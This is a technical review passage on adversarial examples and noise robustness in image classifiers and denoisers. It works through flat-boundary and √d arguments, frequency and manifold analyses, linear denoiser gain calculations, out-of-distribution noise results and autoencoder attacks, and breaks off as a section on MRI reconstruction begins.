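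In one demonstration of structured noise, Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from randomly shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with one dimension for every 228 in the image. They then searched for the smallest combination of these words that would change the label. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "Pineapple". The law predicts that such a perturbation would be √228, or about 15, times as large as the worst-case perturbation. They note that the example departs from their theory because word patterns do not form a random subspace. The attacker chose the strength of each word. If w has no special relation to the word patterns, a random mixture of them would be no more dangerous than isotropic noise of the same length, by the argument used above for row noise.

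The tenfold figure depends on measuring size by l2 length. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) ran projected gradient descent inside random subspaces for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Under an l2 limit ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(m/d), in agreement with the earlier law. Under an l-infinity limit, it depended on ε·m/d. A linear model explains the difference. If the attacker may change only m randomly chosen pixels, each by at most ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of |wᵢ| over those pixels, which is a fraction m/d of the sum over all pixels. With 1 per cent of the pixels, the attacker therefore needs a hundred times the ε to produce the same change. In the experiments, success at a fixed ε fell substantially only when the subspace had less than about 10 per cent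 of the dimensions.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

The flat-boundary picture also gives a way to predict the nearest error from the error rate in random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from an image that the classifier gets right and add Gaussian noise. They assume that the noise doesn't change the correct label, so the classifier is wrong everywhere beyond the boundary. Let μ be its error rate. An error occurs when the noise component along the normal exceeds D. The component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. Solving for D gives

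D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. This distance does not depend on the dimension, but the typical length of the noise does. In three dimensions, that length is 0.1 × √3 = 0.17, less than the distance to the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the error. A classifier that is correct on 99 per cent of random perturbations of length 5.54 can therefore still fail on a chosen one of length 0.23.

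Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image they found the σ that gave a 1 per cent error rate, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line for a linear model. In one slice through an ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 and length 31.4 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of samples. The formula predicts that label at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at it succeeded at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri" at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong label doesn't determine the distance to the nearest error.

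Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to derive a bound that holds for boundaries of any shape. If the error rate under the noise is μ < ½, the median distance from a *noisy* image to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This holds because, among all error regions with the same probability under the noise, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) has the fewest noisy images close to it. With μ = 1 per cent and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. Raising the bound to 0.5 at the same σ would require an error rate of about three in ten million. The five models they tested were already close to the bound.

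The theorem does not apply to the clean image. A classifier that is wrong only on points more than 5.7 from the clean image would also have an error rate of about 1 per cent at σ = 0.1 in 3,072 dimensions, because about 1 per cent of noise samples are longer than 5.7. Yet the nearest error to the clean image would be 5.7 away, not 0.23. Experiments have found that real decision boundaries are roughly flat on this scale, which is why adversarial perturbations of clean images are so small.

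Other theorems try to show that errors must lie close to clean images, provided that each class is spread widely enough over the space of images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this assumption on photographs of seeds and food and on AI-generated pictures. They estimated the volume each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With volumes this small, one of the best-known bounds on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero and therefore gives no information.

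Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nevertheless found that attacks became easier at higher resolution, in that they needed a smaller change per pixel. They trained separate networks on the same pictures at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. For one network on the seed pictures, the mean squared change per component needed to fool it on 90 per cent of images fell from 0.000242 to 0.0000432. Because the number of components rose 39-fold, the total length of the perturbation still increased, from about 1.7 to 4.6. Random noise with a fixed σ would have become more than six times as long. The gap between random and chosen perturbations therefore widened as the √d argument predicts, but they leave open whether this was due to the data or the networks.

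### One phenomenon or two

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and errors in random noise are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". If that is right, training against either should help with both. They compared ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained on images with Gaussian noise and with classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with adversarial perturbations computed against the current network. Both methods increased the noise level σ that classifiers tolerated and the distance to the nearest error. Several published defences that only made the attacker's gradients useless did not improve performance in Gaussian noise, which also fits the conclusion.

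Noise training increased the tolerated σ more than adversarial training did, but adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. The adversarially trained classifier also deviated most from the linear prediction, with errors farther away than its performance in noise implied. The differences are larger for other kinds of corruption. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five corruption strengths. The noise-trained classifier was trained on noise with σ up to 0.1.

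| Corruption | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 77.0 |

Adversarial training and training with noise both improved accuracy on images with shot noise and reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary classifier got 86 per cent right, the adversarially trained one 55 per cent and the noise-trained one 19 per cent.

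MNIST is a clearer exception. An adversarially trained digit classifier that resists small perturbations got 78.2 per cent right in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, whereas an ordinary one got 96.9 per cent. The adversarially trained one had apparently learned to threshold each pixel to black or white. Thresholding removes small changes to a pixel but not large ones, and it violates the assumption that the model is linear.

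The thesis therefore holds for classifiers with nearly flat boundaries, and training can weaken the connection. Even where it holds, training on random noise is unlikely to close the gap. With a flat boundary, doubling the tolerated σ doubles the distance to the nearest error, so their ratio stays the same. Moving the nearest error to a distance of 1 would require an error rate of 1 per cent at σ = 0.43. A CIFAR-10 classifier that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.25 still misclassified 38 per cent of the noisy test images.

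The shape of the boundary also affects whether random noise added to an image after an attack can undo the attack. If a perturbation has carried the image a distance t past a flat boundary, the noisy image stays on the wrong side with probability Φ(t/σ), which is 50 per cent at t = 0 and 98 per cent at t = 2σ. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, argue that if errors occupied thin filaments, noise would usually push the image out of them. It would do so less often if the errors filled a compact ball. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, adding noise in both training and use raised accuracy under an l-infinity attack from 0.2 to 25.5 per cent, but only to 12.0 per cent when the attacker allowed for the randomness. Training with noise also moves the boundary, so these figures do not show which shape the errors have.

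### Where the perturbations lie in frequency

Any image can be written as a sum of waves, where low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness and high frequencies carry fine detail. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, while independent Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies. An early hypothesis was that adversarial perturbations lie mainly at high frequencies, in which case blurring or JPEG compression should remove them.

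Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added single waves of l2 length 4 to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. An ordinary classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made classifiers far less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. When the researchers added Gaussian noise filtered to a narrow low-frequency band and scaled to length 8, the ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained one. Training on isotropic noise had thus made the classifier worse at handling one kind of structured noise, even though that noise was random and not chosen to cause errors.

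Yin and colleagues also computed adversarial perturbations for both classifiers. Those for the ordinary classifier were spread across all frequencies, which gave them more high-frequency content than natural images have, while those for the adversarially trained classifier were mostly low-frequency. They warned that these spectra depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation. They also explained that removing high frequencies is a poor defence because an ordinary classifier has weaknesses at nearly every frequency, so an attacker restricted to low ones should still find errors easily.

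In later work, the pattern also depends on the data and the network. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found marked differences between classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on data derived from ImageNet. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), CIFAR-10 classifiers are vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, while classifiers for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are vulnerable mainly at low ones. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), perturbations against an ordinary ImageNet network had less high-frequency content than those against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

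Which frequencies do the damage also depends on the network's architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed the high frequencies from adversarial images and then restored them step by step. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40 per cent and then fell to zero, so the middle and high frequencies did the damage. With vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, low frequencies alone produced an accuracy gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between clean and adversarial images. Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the harmful band can make convolutional networks less vulnerable. Their experiment supports this only for static attacks, which do not take the filter into account.

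More recent attacks support the 2019 warning. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using perturbations restricted to one frequency band. With each pixel changed by at most 8/255, low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79 per cent of samples and high-frequency attacks on 82 per cent. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) constructs perturbations through the decoder of an image generator, and most of their energy is at the lowest frequencies. Filtering out any one fixed band would therefore leave an attacker other frequencies to use.

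Frequency also matters when noise is generated without using the image's content. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested such noise at different frequencies, keeping its strength equal. Accuracy fell most at the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive, as the calculation for row noise predicts.

### Off the manifold and on it

Another explanation is that natural images lie near a manifold and a classifier trains only on images close to it, so training does not directly control how the classifier behaves a short way off. Some evidence suggests that adversarial perturbations lead off the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) examined embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a vision-language model converts images, and found that embeddings of adversarial images had more energy than those of clean images in directions that clean images rarely use. This result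 applies to the embeddings, not the pixels.

Adversarial perturbations and random noise both move an input off the manifold. The difference is that an adversarial perturbation is aligned with a direction in which the classifier's output changes quickly.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. They started from images of random noise and changed the pixels until the network was confident of a given class, then calculated the effective dimension of the resulting images as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues propose that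 a region filling so many dimensions must pass close to every image, which would explain why a small perturbation is enough to enter it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, though the regions of the most robust network still had about 250 dimensions.

The correlation is good evidence that high dimension and nearby errors go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. The starting images vary in all 3,072 dimensions. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the final images keep nearly all of that variation, so the measured dimension must be high. High dimension and nearby errors may therefore both reflect the same weakness.

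Salvatore and colleagues also cite earlier work that found adversarial examples on the manifold itself, so leaving the manifold cannot explain every adversarial example. Even a denoiser that projected inputs perfectly onto the manifold would leave these examples unchanged.

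## Why a denoiser trained on random noise lets structured perturbations through

A denoiser has to preserve the differences between clean images, or it would return the same picture every time. If a perturbation resembles one of those differences, no denoiser can remove it without damaging real images. Isotropic noise bears little resemblance to them, because its magnitude is spread evenly over all directions, while images vary strongly in only a few. For Gaussian data, one can calculate exactly how much of each kind of perturbation gets through.

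### A case with an exact answer

Suppose the clean images have 784 pixels and follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Along a principal direction in which they have variance λ, the best denoiser for noise with standard deviation σ has the gain

λ/(λ + σ²).

This is the earlier rule for a single weight, applied to each direction separately. *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper, 2018) shows how gradient descent reaches it. Averaged over the noise, the loss of a linear DAE is the error on clean inputs plus ½σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of the whole map from input to output. Bishop's penalty has the same form, but in a linear network it is exact at any noise level because there are no higher-order terms to neglect. From suitable starting weights, the training equations split into one for each principal direction, and each gain settles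 at the value above, with high-variance directions settling first. The theory also approximated training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fairly well.

Now suppose the images have variance 1 in 16 signal directions and 0.001 in the other 768. This roughly imitates data close to a flat 16-dimensional manifold. With σ = 0.1, the gain is 1/1.01 = 0.990 in the signal directions and 0.001/0.011 = 0.091 in the rest.

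Gaussian noise enters this denoiser with a length of about 2.8 and leaves with a length of about

0.1 × √(16 × 0.990² + 768 × 0.091²) = 0.47.

The denoiser removes 97 per cent of the random noise's squared length. A perturbation of length 2.8 that lies entirely in the signal directions still has a length of 2.77 after denoising, almost six times the length of the remaining noise.

A random mixture of the 16 signal patterns gets through as well as a perturbation computed for a particular image, so the result applies to structured noise in general. How much of a perturbation survives depends on the share of its squared length that falls in the signal directions. If the share is a half, 70 per cent of the length survives. If it is zero, only 9 per cent survives, compared with 17 per cent for isotropic noise, so structure can also make noise easier to remove. For photographs, soft blotches and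 broad stripes are probably among the harder cases, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

The gain of 0.990 is the result of correct training. The denoiser's mean squared error, which includes both the signal it loses and the noise it passes on, is 0.86, compared with 7.84 without denoising. Lowering the gain in the signal directions to 0.5 would halve the structured perturbation, but it would also halve the differences between images, which would raise the error to 4.7.

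### Average gain and largest gain

The same contrast holds for any denoiser when the perturbations are small enough for its Jacobian J to describe their effect. Random noise with standard deviation σ then changes the output by a mean squared length of σ²‖J‖²_F, where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The square of this norm is the sum of the squared gains along a set of perpendicular directions. An attacker cares about the spectral norm, which is the largest gain in any direction. In the Gaussian example, the Frobenius norm is 4.69, which corresponds to a typical gain of 4.69/28 = 0.17, while the spectral norm is 0.99.

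Training on random noise penalises the Frobenius norm of the denoiser's Jacobian, as in the small-noise loss that Alain and Bengio derived. The penalty is the same for a Jacobian with a gain of 0.17 in every direction as for one with a gain of 4.69 in a single direction and zero in all others. Random noise of length 2.8 has a root-mean-square length of 0.47 after passing through either one. A perturbation of the same length, chosen to be amplified as much as possible, has a length of 0.47 after passing through the first and 13 after passing through the second. How the gains are distributed depends on the other part of the loss, the reconstruction error, which pushes the gain up in directions where the data vary.

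The directions with high gain are easy to find by power iteration, which means starting with a random perturbation, measuring how the output changes, rescaling that change to a fixed length and using it as the next perturbation. In the Gaussian example, the signal directions hold 2 per cent of the perturbation's squared length at the start, 71 per cent after one round and 99.7 per cent after two.

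*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) used power iteration to measure the ten largest gains of each denoiser in three image generators trained on ImageNet. The inputs were validation images with noise added at 19 different strengths. The generators that made better pictures had larger gains, particularly at high and medium noise, but the average denoising errors of the three were too similar to rank them. A low average error is therefore weak evidence about the largest gain, even among networks trained on the same data.

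Graikos and colleagues also trained networks with an extra loss term that encouraged larger gains along the principal directions, and the generated pictures improved. If this holds more widely, work on better generators will tend to produce denoisers that respond more strongly to some small perturbations. However, the experiments involved no attacks, and these denoisers operate on compressed codes of images instead of pixels. The measured gains may also be too low, because power iteration reliably finds the largest gain only when the Jacobian is symmetric. The Jacobian of an ideal denoiser is symmetric, but *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) reports that the Jacobians of trained denoisers deviate from this ideal form.

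Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the average gain of a pixel-space diffusion model on CIFAR-10. The model adds noise to an image and then removes it over many steps. Liu and Wei kept its internal randomness fixed so that only the input changed. At one setting, the gain for small random perturbations was 0.23. Based on a theoretical analysis, they attribute this reduction to the model shrinking perturbations that lead off the image manifold while leaving those along it largely intact, as in the Gaussian example.

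### Adding a linear classifier

A perturbation that gets through the denoiser does harm only if it also changes the classifier's answer. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score w·D(x) from the denoised image D(x), where w has length 1. Ten per cent of w's squared length lies in the signal directions, and the other 90 per cent lies in directions where the images hardly vary. The table shows how much a perturbation of length 1 changes the score.

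| Perturbation | Classifier alone | With denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, typical change | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| Static attack | 1 | 0.18 |
| Adaptive attack | 1 | 0.32 |

The static attack points along w. The denoiser multiplies its signal part by 0.990 and the rest by 0.091, so the score changes by 0.1 × 0.990 + 0.9 × 0.091 = 0.18. The adaptive attack points along Jᵀw, which changes the score by the length of that vector:

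√(0.1 × 0.990² + 0.9 × 0.091²) = 0.32.

This attack has 93 per cent of its squared length in the signal directions. The static attack has only 10 per cent there, so the denoiser removes most of it. Someone who tested the denoiser with static attacks would conclude that it forces an attacker to use a perturbation 5.5 times as large, when the true factor is 3.1.

A factor of 3.1 is still a real improvement, because the denoiser keeps clean images about as far from the decision boundary as before, reducing the spread of their scores only from 0.318 to 0.313. The size of the improvement depends on how much the classifier relied on directions in which the data hardly vary. If w lay entirely in the signal directions, the denoiser would weaken the adaptive attack by only 1 per cent.

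With or without the denoiser, the worst-case change in score from an adversarial perturbation is √784 = 28 times the typical change from a random perturbation of the same length. A linear denoiser followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier, with weights Jᵀw, so the √d calculation for a flat boundary applies to the combination. The denoiser reduces both changes by the same factor, and no other linear denoiser could lower the ratio between them.

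### Where an ideal denoiser amplifies

In the linear example every gain is below 1, so adding the denoiser can only make the classifier harder to attack. The example therefore cannot explain why Gu and Rigazio found that even smaller adversarial perturbations fooled their digit classifiers once they put a DAE in front. A linear denoiser also has the same Jacobian at every input, whereas a nonlinear one can have low gain near one image and high gain near another.

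Even an ideal denoiser can have gains above 1. According to the formula that Kadkhodaie and colleagues give, its Jacobian is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by σ². In the earlier example with the two values −1 and 1, reducing the noise from σ = 0.5 to 0.3 raises the slope midway between them from 4 to 1/0.09, or about 11. The denoiser is then tanh(x/0.09), so the inputs −0.05 and 0.05, which differ by 0.1, produce outputs of −0.50 and 0.50. At a clean input of 1, the slope is only about one hundred-millionth.

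The steep part hardly affects the training loss, because the slope exceeds 1 only within 0.17 of the midpoint, where just 0.3 per cent of noisy training inputs fall. With less noise, the steep part becomes steeper and narrower, and even fewer inputs fall there. At σ = 0.1 the slope at the midpoint is 100. *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids* (2024) notes that the ideal denoiser's sensitivity can grow without limit at certain inputs as σ goes to zero.

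The gain has an upper bound for any fixed σ, but the bound is too loose to offer protection. *Convergent Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Annealed Noise Levels* (2026) uses the fact that, if all clean images lie within a distance R of the origin, their variance in any direction given a noisy image is at most R², so the gain is at most R²/σ². The example with two values reaches this bound at the midpoint. Images of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1 all lie within 14 of a uniform grey image, which can serve as the origin, so with σ = 0.1 the bound is 14²/0.1² = 19,600.

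An attacker who starts from a clean image must first push the input to the steep part between two clusters, so a high slope there does not by itself help. Starting at 1 in the example with σ = 0.3, the most damaging perturbation relative to its size is about −1.14. It changes the output by 1.91, an amplification of only 1.7. With two equally common values, the amplification stays below 2 at every noise level. It can be larger if one value is much rarer, because the steep part then lies closer to the rare value.

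A small perturbation never gets near the midpoint between two plausible images that are far apart. The danger is greater when plausible images differ by a detail about as faint as the noise, such as the presence of a thin stroke. If two such images are 0.6 apart and σ = 0.1, the midpoint is only 0.3 from each, and the slope there is 0.3²/0.1² = 9. A perturbation slightly longer than 0.3 can make the denoiser add or erase the stroke. Noisy or ambiguous inputs may already be in a steep region, where an even smaller perturbation is enough.

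Gains above 1 also occur in trained denoisers. *Proximal Denoiser for Convergent Plug-and-Play Optimization with Nonconvex Regularization* (2022) measured the spectral norm of an image denoiser's Jacobian on noisy test photographs and found values up to 2.76 for noise with σ = 20 on a 0–255 scale. Additional training that pushed the norm below 1 severely worsened the denoising. *Gradient Step Denoiser for convergent Plug-and-Play* (2021) compared successive inputs and outputs of a related denoiser while it was used to sharpen a low-resolution image. Successive outputs sometimes differed by more than the corresponding inputs, even though nobody had chosen the inputs to cause this.

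Some of this amplification is useful, because a denoiser that settles on one plausible image has to change its output quickly as the input moves between alternatives. Graikos and colleagues illustrated this with clusters of points in the plane, where a network trained to have larger gains generated fewer points in the empty space between clusters. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs exactly, so it is harder to say how much of the 2.76 comes from the ideal denoiser and how much from errors in the network.

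### Inputs that training noise does not produce

The length of Gaussian noise hardly varies in high dimensions, so a network receives only a narrow range of inputs in training. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the noisy copies of an image as concentrated near a thin shell of radius σ√d around it. With 784 pixels and σ = 0.1, the radius is 2.8 and the standard deviation of the noise's length is only about 0.07. An image with an adversarial perturbation of length 1 is about 25 standard deviations closer to the original than the noisy copies usually are.

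To test whether networks behave differently away from the shells, Song and colleagues compared denoisers of four sizes trained on ImageNet. They measured how closely each matched the function that exactly minimises the training loss. At most noise levels, this function points to the nearest training image. Larger networks matched it better on the shells and worse elsewhere. The same happened with Gaussian data, where a linear function would have been correct everywhere. Unlike a linear denoiser, a deep network does not have to extend what it has learned on the shell to all other inputs.

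The off-shell inputs in these experiments arose during image generation and were farther from the training images than the noise would have put them. A small perturbation of a clean image is closer than the noise would put it, so it falls inside the shell. The results make it plausible that a network is unreliable there too, but the experiments did not test this.

Many denoisers train on a range of noise levels, which covers more distances from the clean image but does little to cover structured directions. In 784 dimensions, isotropic noise with σ = 0.036 has a typical length of 1, so training on it includes perturbations of that length, but hardly ever one concentrated in a single pattern. The component of this noise along any fixed direction is typically 0.036, while an adversarial perturbation of length 1 has a component of 1 along its own direction, which is 28 times as large. Row noise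 on a 28-by-28 image is a milder case. Isotropic noise of length 1 has a component of about 0.19 within the 28 dimensions of row patterns, whereas row noise has its entire length there.

### Errors close to the clean image

Networks can also make mistakes on random noise when there is very little of it. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment in which Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 faces. The images were grey-scale, 80 by 80 pixels, and the training noise ranged from σ = 0 to 1. Pavlova and Wei started both networks from 200 face images with a known amount of noise, rather than from pure noise, and compared the directions in which the networks moved each image.

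The directions agreed closely at σ = 1 but less closely as the noise weakened. At σ = 0.001 their cosine similarity was only 0.55, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Over repeated denoising steps, the two outputs moved closer together when the noise was strong and further apart when it was weak. The networks had learned the same broad outline of the data but different local detail, so at least one of them must have been wrong close to the clean images.

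The researchers then measured whether denoising brought the images closer to the clean originals. It clearly did when the noise was strong. At σ = 0.05, the improvement was minimal, and at lower noise levels the output was farther from the clean image than the input was. An ideal denoiser cannot do this on average, because returning the input unchanged would be better. The procedure applied the network repeatedly and can add a little noise at each step, which may explain part of the added error. The researchers note that a typical adversarial perturbation is smaller than noise with σ = 0.05, so it falls in the range where the network did little or no good.

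One reason for the weakness may be that low noise contributes little to the training loss. At σ = 0.001, the noise in a picture of 6,400 pixels has a length of only 0.08. If the network's output has an error of 0.1, it is further from the clean picture than the input was, yet the squared error is just 0.01. At σ = 1, the squared length of the noise is 6,400, so a slight improvement there lowers the average loss far more than removing all the error at σ = 0.001 would. Giving low noise more weight might help, though a finite number of images would still leave the finest details of the distribution uncertain.

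Two sets of artificial data show what such errors look like when the right answer is known. In the first, a set of disk pictures, Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their network kept unneeded oscillating patterns. The pictures varied in only five ways: the disk's two position coordinates, its size, its brightness, and the brightness of the background. The network kept more unneeded patterns as the noise became weaker, so a faint ripple matching one of them would survive denoising even though no disk in the data had one.

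Pavlova and Wei also tested three kinds of denoising network on clusters of points in the plane, for which they could calculate the score exactly. They trained each network on up to 100,000 points. All three learned the score well when the clusters were round and well separated. When long, thin clusters formed a spiral, all three moved points straight towards the centre instead of following the curve.

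## How far denoised outputs go wrong under unfamiliar noise

A denoiser can do harm even when no classifier uses its output. A radiologist reading a scan or a biologist counting cells relies on the image itself, so it matters how far the denoised image is from the true image.

The gain for a perturbation δ, ‖D(x + δ) − D(x)‖ divided by ‖δ‖, leaves out any error the denoiser would have made anyway. Papers on image restoration more often report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which counts every error. If e is the root-mean-square error per pixel on the 0–255 scale, then

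PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/e),

measured in decibels (dB). Higher values are better. A photograph with Gaussian noise of σ = 15 has a PSNR of 24.6 dB. Each gain of 3 dB halves the squared error, and 10 dB divides it by ten. If the output has a lower PSNR than the input, the denoiser has made the picture worse.

### Random noise of the wrong kind

In *Masked Image Training for Generalizable Deep Image Denoising* (2023), Chen, Gu and colleagues trained several networks on photographs with Gaussian noise of σ = 15 and tested them on other noise. The networks included DnCNN, a convolutional network from 2017, and two newer transformers, SwinIR and Restormer.

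One test comes close to a matched comparison. The researchers smoothed independent Gaussian noise by replacing each value with the average over a 3-by-3 square, which produces soft blotches. Averaging nine independent values divides the standard deviation by three, so noise that starts at σ = 45 ends up at 15, the same strength as in training. The only difference from the training noise is that neighbouring pixels are correlated. The noisy pictures should have a PSNR of about 24.6 dB, and the table shows the networks' results on them.

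| Network | PSNR after denoising (dB) |
|---|---|
| Restormer | 23.06 |
| SwinIR | 27.38 |
| DnCNN | 28.17 |
| Transformer with masked training | 28.84 |

*Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (Shukla and Nair, 2026) reports that Restormer reached between 33 and 35 dB on four sets of photographs with independent noise of this strength, which means it removed almost 90 per cent of the squared error. On the blotches, SwinIR removed a little under half of the squared error, and Restormer's output had about 40 per cent more squared error than its input. The theory of gains predicts that blotches are harder to remove, but not that a denoiser will add error, so Restormer must also have responded badly to an unfamiliar input.

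The other tests are harder to interpret because the noise was often stronger than in training. With Poisson noise, which imitates shot noise, SwinIR fell to 19.3 dB at the highest level. Poisson noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and at that level a pixel of brightness 100 has noise with a standard deviation of 35, more than twice the training value. Much of the loss may therefore come from training at a single noise level rather than from structure in the noise.

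Chen and colleagues argue instead that a network can reduce its loss by learning to recognise the training noise, which is easier than learning what images look like. To test this, they trained SwinIR on microscope pictures of stained tissue with Gaussian noise, then gave it noisy photographs, which it still denoised. They reason that it should have failed if it had relied on knowledge of tissue.

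The experiment shows that the network did not need information about the objects in a photograph. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned the noise instead of image content. Tissue and photographs share local features such as edges and smooth areas, so a network that had learned only those features would also have passed the test. A denoiser has to use the properties of both image and noise, since the ideal gain depends on both.

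Chen and colleagues' remedy brings back the masking noise of the first DAEs. In training, they add Gaussian noise to the input and hide a random 75 to 85 per cent of its pixels, which the network must fill in from the rest. Because no pixels are hidden in normal use, a network trained this way tends to produce pictures that are too bright. Masking a similar share of the values inside the transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different positions, corrects this. On a mixture of several kinds of noise, the network reached 29.74 dB with both masks, 29.17 dB with only the attention mask and 26.96 dB with only the input mask. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses some fine detail.

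The advantage of masked training varies widely with the type of noise. At the highest level of Poisson noise, it reached 25.5 dB, 6 dB more than SwinIR. On simulated noise from a camera's image processing, it only matched DnCNN, at 29.44 dB, while Restormer scored 19.31 dB. The newer, more powerful networks often did worse in these tests, so a good score on Gaussian noise doesn't reliably predict performance on other kinds.

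Real camera noise shows most clearly how much the mismatch degrades denoising. On ten smartphone photographs, the network trained on Gaussian noise reached 32.11 dB, and masked training raised this to 33.01 dB. Training from scratch on just two pairs of real noisy and clean photographs helped far more, reaching 38.36 dB with less than a quarter of the squared error of the network trained on Gaussian noise. The best result, 39.11 dB, came from masked training on clean images followed by masked training on the two pairs.

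The 2026 work by Shukla and Nair adds two common disturbances. JPEG compression rounds off the strengths of wave patterns within small blocks of an image, and chroma subsampling stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Both leave structured errors that depend on the picture. In the examples shown, Restormer's and DnCNN's results got noticeably worse after mild JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 90 per cent, and DnCNN's also did after chroma subsampling. These examples are individual pictures, so they don't establish how often such failures happen.

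### Attacks on an autoencoder's output

An attacker can try to spoil a reconstruction by looking for the perturbation that changes the output most, or for one that turns the output into a particular other image. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) took the second approach in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. They searched for a small change to the input that would bring its hidden code close to that of a target image, so that the decoder would reconstruct the target.

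A DAE is trained with noise in its input, while a variational autoencoder has noise in its code. The variational encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each component of the code, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a random code drawn from that distribution. Tabacof and colleagues attacked both variational and ordinary autoencoders and found them much more resistant than classifiers. One reason is that an autoencoder has no decision boundary, and many output pixels must change by a large amount to turn one digit into another. If the gain is 2, an output change of length 6 needs an input change of length 3.

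The resistance may also be partly an artefact of the search. By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient is a product that includes the transposed weight matrix of every layer. Where a matrix has singular values close to zero, the gradient shrinks as it passes back to the input, and the search can stop before it finds a harmful perturbation, even though one exists. The damage found by the attack is therefore a lower bound on the possible damage.

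*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018) later tested attacks on three models and found DRAW the most resistant. DRAW builds its picture in repeated steps and uses attention to select parts of it. In *Adversarial robustness of β-VAE through the lens of local geometry*, Khan and Storkey link the vulnerability to the directions in which the encoder is most sensitive, which attackers exploit.

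Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, found that making a variational autoencoder more robust reduced the quality of its reconstructions. They recovered much of the lost quality with a model that has several levels of code. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, derived margins around an input within which they can give some guarantee about the reconstruction. Böing, Roy and colleagues, in *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a framework for bounding an autoencoder's worst-case error. Neither variational nor ordinary autoencoders train on noisy inputs, though, so these results are only indirect evidence about DAEs.

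### The dispute over medical scans

The most serious disagreement about attacks on outputs concerns image reconstruction. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures an image's frequency components rather than its pixels, and recording only some of them makes the scan faster. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is the image, the matrix A describes the incomplete measurement and e is noise. A network has to reconstruct x from y. Computed tomography (CT) involves the same problem with a different A.

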